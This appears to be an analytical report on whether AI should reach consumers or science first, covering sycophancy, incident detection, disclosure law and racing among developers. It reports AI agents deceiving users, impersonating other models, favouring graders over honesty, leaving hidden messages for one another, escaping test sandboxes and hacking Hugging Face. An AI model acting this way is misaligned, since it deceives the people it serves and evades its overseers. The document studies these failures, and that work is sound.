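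A handful of experts sensed the fault first, before any launch. If OpenAI had acted on their judgement, it would not have taken a mass release to reveal the problem, and the company has since promised to let such concerns block a release. A trial with scientists might also have revealed it, since many of them would have objected to praise for a bad hypothesis. But OpenAI would have learned much less about the harm, because a trial with vetted scientists would not have shown how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company called this one of its biggest lessons and said it had not seen as much of this use a year before.

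The abruptness of the change also helped users notice the flattery quickly, because they could compare the new GPT-4o with the previous week's version. If the flattery had increased gradually over a year of small updates, fewer people might have noticed. The small steps that make iterative deployment safer could therefore also hide a slow drift.

### Misbehaviour that users posted online

Flattery is visible in the reply itself, but an AI system that conceals what it has done is harder to catch. Researchers call this scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Until recently, most evidence of it came from experiments, which critics found artificial. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for it in real use by searching for conversations that people had posted on X.

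The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word for scheming or an expression of shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed real scheming or related behavior, such as open disobedience. The researchers instructed it to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those that described the same event, which left 698 incidents.

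To check the scoring, two people rated 52 of the posts by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. This agreement is respectable, but the sample is small, and Opus 4.6 was also among the models users were complaining about.

Most of the incidents were minor. Of the 698, 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. The highest-scoring incident, at 8, involved an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him for "gatekeeping". Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and they admit that many of the worst cases, such as deleted databases, may have come from misread instructions rather than a hidden aim.

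The monthly count of recognised failures rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. The count could have risen because AI systems schemed at a higher rate, because there were more sessions, or because users recognised more of the failures they saw. Developers released several more capable agents during those five months, and many people began using them. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate these causes because they had no figure for the total number of sessions.

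Their data does show that users can be slow to recognize misbehavior when the system hides what it did. One agent, asked by its user to start another company's model, failed and then impersonated that model for seven hours before it confessed. Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. A deleted folder is easier to notice, which may be one reason so many of the reports concern coding agents.

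The other reason is who uses X. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their sample leans towards technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, and that it misses people who don't recognise odd behaviour or whose employers forbid them to share it. They also found that the AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on news reports, held only a small fraction of their cases. So the study supports general release, but more because it reaches skilled people whom no vetting scheme would have included than because it reaches the average consumer.

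### How much do scientists check?

In the invented figures, scientists recognize half of all failures and consumers recognize one in a thousand. Surveys suggest that scientists do a lot of checking but are falling behind on it.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters of checking every week, which few consumers can do.

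However, about 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. Some 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. As Hall notes, the researchers found their scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI, who may have more untested ideas than their colleagues. Even so, the result weakens the claim that science checks everything, since AI has made ideas much easier to generate but experiments only slightly cheaper.

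Even when a backlog doesn't prevent a laboratory from recognizing failures, it delays recognition, and the simple model leaves out this delay. A laboratory that takes six months to test a suggestion may still catch half the failures, but six months late, whereas OpenAI's users needed three days.

Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warned of this problem in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They wrote that an abundance of AI-generated hypotheses could hinder science unless reliable verification methods grew with it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating such ideas the biggest question research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

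Scientists also don't check every answer when they are at the keyboard. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. A follow-up could be a question or a request for changes as well as a check, so they probably checked within the chat less than a third of the time. They may also have checked outside the chat.

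Scientists are good at spotting weak ideas when asked directly for a judgement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for the puzzles in recent papers, then asked the papers' own authors to rate them. 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, and they marked weak ideas harshly. Language models that rated hypotheses on the same scale put nearly everything in the upper middle, and their scores correlated only loosely with the scientists' (at most 0.35). When proposing hypotheses, models also rarely suggested that an expected effect would not exist. Authors did this in only 0.8% of papers, but in about nine in ten of those cases no model did.

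Bao and colleagues regard this reluctance to say no as a kind of sycophancy. It is a mild form of misalignment, because a scientist who asks for an assessment wants a frank one. Their study suggests that scientists would have recognised the fault, and it also shows how a laboratory could lose that advantage by having another AI system sort the hypotheses. This is the obvious way to clear a backlog of AI-generated hypotheses, but AI judges are lenient, particularly about the novelty of hypotheses that AI wrote.

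All of these studies are about wrong or weak answers. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that Codreanu's survey does not establish that AI systems deceive scientists or sabotage their experiments. The survey doesn't rule that out either, and checking an answer may reveal nothing about how the AI system reached it. Some research agents also overstate their results, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

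### Early users also shape the failures

The first use of a model can change what goes wrong with its successors, because developers train models on feedback from the work they expect the models to do. The comparison so far leaves out this effect because it holds the failures constant and varies only the users.

Consumer products encourage companies to train models on user approval. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A company that releases to consumers first collects a lot of this feedback and has commercial reasons to use it.

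Some scientific problems, including the kind Hassabis looks for, have answers that a computer can score automatically. Developers can train models on these problems with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to solve the problem, but it may also learn to work out what the grader scores highly.

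A model that pleases its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They made two copies of OpenAI's o3 at the same stage of training. They trained one copy further on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies a coding job that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

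A copy from late in o3's training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78, so training had made the model much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers as training went on. These were intermediate versions from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used.

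Heavy use would be a poor way to find this fault, because in most sessions the grader's preferences would match the developer's and users would see a model that does good work. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary chat but think about graders during long tasks that resemble its training. If so, scientists or programmers who hand over long tasks would be more likely to see the grader-focused behaviour than consumers, who would mainly see the chat behaviour.

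Deploying AI in science first would not necessarily have produced models that please graders instead of models that flatter users. OpenAI trained o3 on graded tasks while ChatGPT was its main product, because coding and mathematics are valuable in every market. Bao and colleagues also found that models without training on human preferences did not consistently propose more negative hypotheses, and they suspect this is partly because the scientific literature favours positive results. The first users influence the mix of faults, but a general model is likely to have some of both.

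The people whose feedback produced a fault are often not the best people to find it. Consumers who give a thumbs-up to flattery won't report it, and a laboratory that scores an AI system with the same kind of program that trained it will find very little wrong. In mathematics this may not matter, since a proof that passes a reliable checker is correct whatever the model was optimizing for. In biology, a simulator's score is only an estimate, and a real experiment can reveal that a model has merely learned to score well in the simulator. Those experiments are slow, however, and untested hypotheses are now piling up.

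## Who would find out when something goes wrong?

When a user recognises a failure, other people need to hear about it too. The developer needs to know so it can repair the model, rival developers so they can check their own models for the same fault, and regulators and the public so they can respond. All these groups could learn of GPT-4o's flattery within days because users posted their conversations, but a laboratory, a firm or the developer itself can keep a fault quiet.

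### From a harm to a public record

Much of what outsiders know about AI incidents in general comes from public databases, which draw mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters an event must pass through to enter these databases. First, the harm has to happen in a way that somebody could detect. Second, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure rather than bad luck or human error. Third, a record, such as a saved chat or a log file, has to exist and survive. Fourth, the record has to reach a person who reports it. Fifth, a database has to pick up the report, and sixth, the event has to fit that database's definition of an incident.

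An incident has to pass all six filters to reach the database, so differences at each one multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that each filter lets through 90% of one kind of harm and 50% of another. About 53% of the first kind would end up in the database, compared with 1.6% of the second. The second kind would look about 34 times rarer, even if both were equally common.

Harm to consumers often becomes public easily. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral, forcing the company to issue a statement. By contrast, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each person loses a little, none can afford to sue, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Secrecy can also keep an incident from the public after people have detected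 and recorded it, as when a government suppresses a terrorism case on national security grounds.

When AI fails in scientific work, some of the steps by which the failure becomes publicly known would probably work well and others badly. If an AI agent quietly changed some measurements in a drug company's laboratory, the company's good records would give it a fair chance of tracing the error. But its staff may blame a faulty instrument, and even if they blame the agent, the company has commercial reasons not to disclose the failure. University scientists might be more forthcoming because they earn credit for publishing surprising results, including AI failures.

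### What the databases miss

The two best-known databases work differently. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors, and held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its submissions, mostly after happening to read an article. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort news stories, and held 9,218 incidents. It processes stories in four-day windows, so an incident still in the news a month later may appear as several.

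Mengesha and colleagues compared database entries with an estimate of how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who sought support. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and figures on how often its models responded badly. They combined these with estimates of the number of American chatbot users, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's.

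| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds and the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough, and the researchers put the chance that more people were at risk while each conversation became safer at about 59%. The comparison with the database is also a little unfair, since most bad responses presumably led to no injury that a newspaper could report. But it shows that even for consumer products, the number of recorded incidents can be a poor guide to how often AI systems fail. If science had come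 first, the databases would probably hold fewer incidents, and some people would take that as evidence of safety.

The best information in this case came from the developer, which could search its users' conversations. A developer that served only scientists could publish the same kind of figure, but bereaved families and their lawyers would put less pressure on it to do so.

### What companies tell investors

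Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and that duty might bring some quieter harms to light. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company involved in an incident had ever mentioned that type of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, the data included filings from both before and after the event.

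In half of the 1,901 cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors or is compromised by an attack, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news or to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues compare two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings had warned of. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and the filings mentioned no such risk.

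US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company has to disclose a harm to strangers only if that harm might cost it money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales.

Even the 67% overstates disclosure, because a company gets credit for having warned of a type of risk, often in a general sentence about its use of AI, even if it told no one about the incident itself. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The incidents come from public databases, so the study also leaves out everything that the funnel had already stopped. Universities, armies and most privately owned companies make no such filings, so deploying AI to them first would remove even this source of information.

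### What the law requires

Reporting duties vary with the type of use. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general models must report them to the EU's AI Office. The authorities have no duty to publish the reports. The Act also has three exclusions that affect deployment order:

- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that someone has built and put to use solely for scientific research and development.
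- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.
- Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Two US state laws require the largest AI developers to report safety incidents to the state, whoever their customers are. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The laws cover only severe events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires developers to tell the public. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports as of May 2026.

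Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that these laws work poorly for internal deployment. They identify three gaps.

The first is uncertainty about what the laws cover. The EU Act exempts research before a system goes "into service", but defines that phrase to include a company's own use. A developer whose model writes code for the next model is arguably both doing research and putting the model into service. The two state laws mention internal use and require developers to send officials confidential summaries of the risks of that use every quarter. They also require developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines how much use is extensive.

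The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is timing. Somebody can assess each version of a customer product before its release. But a developer can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to more of the company's computers and let it direct other models, all without anything that looks like a release. The developer decides which of these changes are large enough to report.

The third gap is that regulators don't know what to ask about. Users, journalists and competitors draw attention to a public product whatever its developer says, but not to an internal model. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and training data, but they would first have to know that the developer had something worth examining. New York will make large developers register, so officials will know who they are, but registration won't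 give officials any information about the models they run. California protects certain employees who report dangers.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads the Act more broadly. On this reading, a company that starts using its own AI system has put it into service, so the Act applies as if the company had sold it. Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any use, inside or outside the company. Article 2(6) exempts only systems built and used solely for science, and the Act treats research aimed at a product differently. A model that helps its developer build the next commercial model would therefore be covered. Apollo Research accepts that the question is still open, especially for general models not yet built into a larger system.

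If Apollo Research is right, the exclusion for science matters less to deployment order than it first appears. A general model offered to chemists would not qualify, because its developer did not build it solely for science, though a tool built only for university biologists could. But a wider reading of the law would do little about Kwon and Casper's third gap, because a duty is hard to enforce when the model it applies to is hidden.

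| Use | Does the EU AI Act apply? | Who else might notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Yes | Users, journalists, independent researchers |
| Business automation | Yes | Clients and their staff |
| Science, with a general model | Yes, on Apollo Research's reading | Other laboratories |
| Science, with a tool built only for it | No | Other laboratories |
| A developer's own work | Disputed | Employees who speak out, outside victims |
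| Testing before any use | No | Employees who speak out, outside victims |
| Defence only | No | Very few people |

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the model had no customers who could have warned about its behavior.

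Some people inside OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. Late that month, a team noticed such activity, as well as messages that agents were leaving for one another. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation into trouble on the same internal system, but the people leading it did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. They repaired the system and testing resumed. The agents regained internet access by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's computers by 11 July.

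Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. It detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and informed the police. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which correctly blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but could not name the model. The company thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model that had none. Both guesses suggest a person with bad intentions. So for five days the public record described what looked like misuse, when the cause was misalignment in a developer's own test.

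OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and announced the link the next day. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had by then caught and stopped the intrusion on its side. Neither the announcement nor the updates OpenAI added a week later mentioned the signs from May.

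Rival developers, who needed details to check their own models, had to wait longer. By 24 July, Fortune (2026) was reporting that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more information about the attack. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the first unauthorised internet access |
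|---|---|---|
| Agent first reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 0 |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's computers | 11 July | 46 |
| Hugging Face tells the public | 16 July | 51 |
| OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm | 19 July | 54 |
| OpenAI says its models were responsible | 21 July | 56 |
| OpenAI publishes its technical report | 26 August | 92 |

A reporting deadline would have made little difference in July. If California's 15 days had begun with the alarm on 19 July, they would have ended on 3 August, well after OpenAI's announcement. If they had begun in late May, they would have ended in June, before the attack. But it is doubtful that a few agents leaving messages would have counted as a critical safety incident, and the people who saw the messages did not recognise their importance. Information about the problem was held up inside the company, between the team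 that detected it and the leaders who could have acted on it.

The authorities responded much more slowly than the public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company's announcement. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the suit. The state is asking a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations.

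Bonta's complaint includes a rare figure for how much a developer discloses. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. The numbers are allegations in a lawsuit, and many of the incidents may have been minor. If they are right, outsiders had heard of about a third of the incidents known to OpenAI, one of the world's most closely watched companies.

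OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI has disclosed more than the law clearly required. But the sequence of events gives little reason to think the public would have heard of the May and July failures so soon, or at all, if the agents had never accessed another company's computers.

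### When a government runs the test

A second case, from July 2026, came to light differently because a government body was doing the testing. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its hacking safeguards when the model attacked a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported in October that the attack had done no harm. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

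Here the government ran the test, so part of it could find out before the public did. The main advantage was that a second organisation held the evidence, so the developer could not decide alone what to publish. The institute also had no product to protect, although a test can embarrass the public body that runs it. Government testing did not produce a full account sooner, since the institute took longer to publish its October analysis than OpenAI took to publish its technical report.

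| | Hugging Face attack | AI Security Institute test |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | A government institute |
| Who published an account | The victim, then the developer | The institute and the developer |
| Time to a detailed report | About six weeks from the attack | About three months from the test |

The European Commission may now determine how far the EU's AI Act applies to testing. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

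Even Apollo Research's broad reading of the Act partly supports those lawyers, because it leaves out testing before first use. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents took a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already released that model. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have also promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

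### Do people have to see powerful AI to prepare for it?

Hearing about incidents may not be enough to make people prepare. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, thinks most people cannot imagine powerful AI until they see it at work. In an interview Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, he discussed his company's plan to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without first selling weaker products. The plan would spare its researchers the compromises that market competition forces on them. But he said he now places more importance than he used to on releasing AI gradually and in advance.

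He argues that the danger of future AI comes from its power, which is hard to feel when you read about it instead of watching a system use it. He thinks this is true of most AI researchers too. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become "much more paranoid".

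Some evidence supports this, including Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT came out. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Those cases exist because many families use the product.

Yet the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from a model the public had never used, produced much of the response that Sutskever predicted. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", locked the model away and delayed some of its largest training runs. Fifteen states demanded answers. In June, officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, which was unreleased at the time. So people in power can respond to AI that the public has not seen, as long as somebody shows it to them or it does something alarming.

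However, these officials had lived with chatbots for more than three years by 2026, and many voters had used one. It is hard to say how the officials would have reacted to the same attack if AI had meant AlphaFold and a few closed laboratories. They would probably have understood it less well, and a developer could more easily have described it as an ordinary security breach.

Consumer products can also mislead people about what to prepare for. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes learns that it is fluent and sometimes wrong, but not that hundreds of agents can cooperate to break into a company. The lawsuits over chatbots concern children, health and suicide because those are the harms families saw. The public uses released models with their safeguards on, while the incidents of July 2026 involved models running with reduced safeguards.

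Whether deploying AI in science first would leave people unprepared therefore depends mainly on how long the public has to wait and how freely the scientists can talk. A delay of a few weeks, like those of 2026, barely reduces public understanding. Giving a general model to thousands of university researchers for a year would leave the public with second-hand accounts, but there would be many, from people who did not work for the developer. Hassabis's closed facility would be the worst case. Its scientists might understand their system very well, but for ten or twenty years everyone else would have to learn about it from essays, of a kind that Sutskever thinks don't persuade anyone.

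## Does a consumer launch speed up the race between developers?

A consumer launch can speed up a race by showing rival developers what powerful AI can do, bringing in revenue that pays for computing power, attracting investors to the whole field, and threatening other companies' existing business. A launch in science would do some of this too, but usually on a much smaller scale.

### ChatGPT and Google's code red

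Google's management declared a "code red" within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Grant and Metz reported this in the New York Times, using an internal memo and an audio recording, and SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) repeated it on 22 December. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, disrupted the work of numerous groups. The company moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse and harmful content) and other departments to help build and release AI products. These moves were to last until a conference expected in May.

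This is unusually direct evidence of a race between developers, because people whose work included safety moved to product development after a competitor's launch. It doesn't show how many people moved, or whether Google tested its products less carefully as a result.

Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, when ChatGPT launched, so it learned little about what was technically possible. But the company worried about its search engine. Digital advertising had supplied more than 80% of its revenue the year before, and people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. With ChatGPT available to the public, Google could no longer protect both its advertising and its reputation by keeping LaMDA private.

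Rival launches soon followed. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft showed its new Bing the next day. Anthropic's Claude and Ernie Bot, from the Chinese search company Baidu, came out in March. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, Google planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted to add generative AI to every major service with over a billion users within months. Some of the technology predated ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, which powered the new Bing, in August 2022. ChatGPT's clearest effect was therefore on launch dates and on how many people each company assigned to products.

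Google later put pressure on OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own in December 2025 because Google's Gemini was gaining ground.

### Where investors put their money

Before ChatGPT, very little AI investment went to generative AI. *Inside New AI Index*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts private investment in generative AI at roughly $3 billion in 2022 and $25 billion in 2023. The later totals below come from HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The shares for 2022 and 2023 combine figures from two editions, so they are approximate.

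| US$ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI, including mergers | 253 | 201 | 253 | 582 |
| Private investment in AI companies | 113 | 104 | 151 | 345 |
| Private investment in generative AI | About 3 | 25 | Under 57 | 171 |
| Generative AI's share of private investment | 3% | 24% | Under 38% | 50% |

In the first year after ChatGPT's launch, funding for generative AI surged while overall private investment in AI declined, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Corporate investment in AI had peaked at $361 billion in 2021 and did not pass that level until 2025. By then investors had three years of sales and better models to judge by, so the 2025 boom is hard to attribute to a single launch in 2022.

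The figures for generative AI also miss a large part of the response. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) notes that such data exclude listed companies and firms' internal spending. Google's code red, for example, would not appear in them.

### Why AlphaFold started a smaller race

AlphaFold also showed rivals that accurate protein-structure prediction was possible, but their efforts to match it did not lead any large technology company to reorganise itself. After DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, academics led by David Baker at the University of Washington built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it in July 2021. Meta followed with its own protein-structure model in 2022. When Google DeepMind restricted commercial use of AlphaFold 3, several groups built freely usable alternatives.

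One reason is that Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predicted structures, which left competitors little to gain by predicting them again. In the Stanford conversation McDowell published, Hassabis said the results would have been hugely valuable as private property. But AlphaFold had learned from public data, and no single organisation could have pursued more than a fraction of the uses.

Money was also less useful for improving AlphaFold than for improving chatbots. AlphaFold's training data came from decades of laboratory work, which no company could repeat in a few months, whereas chatbots learn from text that already exists. Hassabis said the success of chatbots turned AI into a commercial technology that companies could scale "with engineering and money", and that this changed the competition between them.

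Investors still treat science as a much smaller market. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put about $10.6 billion into AI for pharmaceuticals and $4.8 billion into AI for biotechnology in 2025. They put $143.2 billion into the category that includes AI models and infrastructure, more than nine times as much as the other two combined.

A general model launched for scientists would probably have caused more of a race than AlphaFold did. Rivals would have seen its abilities in published research and could have improved their own models with more computing power. Investors would have realised that a model able to help a chemist write code could also help a bank. But the launch would not have shown that hundreds of millions of people wanted a chatbot, and would have posed little immediate threat to search advertising.

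### Sales now pay for development

Revenue has become far more important to the race than it was in 2022. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reports that Anthropic's sales from July to September 2026 were 12 times those of a year earlier and exceeded its sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. That quarter's revenue was about two thirds of what private investors worldwide put into generative AI in all of 2023.

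Sales also nearly covered Anthropic's operating costs, which include developing new models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, so revenue paid for about 97% of those costs. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

The same filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of sales at the third quarter's rate. A company with such commitments needs its revenue to keep growing quickly, so delaying a model is expensive even if its managers would like more time for testing.

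However, serving customers uses up much of the computing power that their money buys. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, split almost equally between research and development and inference (running finished models for users). Sutskever told Patel that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, was less far behind in research computing than its $3 billion in funding suggested, because companies with products also have to pay for inference, sales staff and engineers to build product features. Safe Superintelligence raised that money without selling anything, so a developer does not need a consumer product to attract investors, although ChatGPT had already made investors much keener on general models.

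Consumers provide only part of this revenue. OpenAI has relied heavily on ChatGPT subscriptions, but Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers. Anthropic could have sold a coding tool to companies and spent the money on more computing power without ever offering the public a chatbot. Keeping advanced AI from consumers while selling it to businesses would therefore have left much of today's funding in place.

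### Anthropic holds back Claude, then releases Claude 3

NDTV reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held back its early version of Claude because it feared starting an arms race and not having enough time to build such systems safely. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic saw no further reason to wait and released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thinks the delay "probably" gained the world a few months and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

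A company that waits alone can hope to gain roughly those few months. If several developers have similar models, holding one back delays the race only until the next developer launches. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were. A longer delay would have required OpenAI and Google to hold back too, and each company to trust the others to keep waiting.

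The decision had some value, since a few months of additional safety research can be useful. But Anthropic did not use its restraint to get an agreement from its rivals, and it bore the commercial cost alone, which few companies would want to do repeatedly.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose strongest version beat GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Some people who worry about AI risk accused the company of contributing to the race it had once tried to avoid. They feared that OpenAI would rush its next model or put less effort into safety. To bring a major release forward by three months, OpenAI would have had to shorten some part of development. Less training would have made the model worse and defeated the purpose, so safety testing would have been one of the easier things to cut.

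Defenders replied that Claude 3 was only slightly ahead of GPT-4, then a year old, and that Google had already published strong results for Gemini Ultra. They also argued that a company with a leading model can influence its rivals' safety practices. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar ones.

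OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3 came out, so Claude 3 did not obviously force an early release. A slower effect would be harder to detect. For example, a company with a smaller lead might assign fewer of its new chips and recruits to safety research, and outsiders would rarely know how many it would have assigned otherwise.

### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of developers trading safety for speed. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

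**score = *c* − *s***

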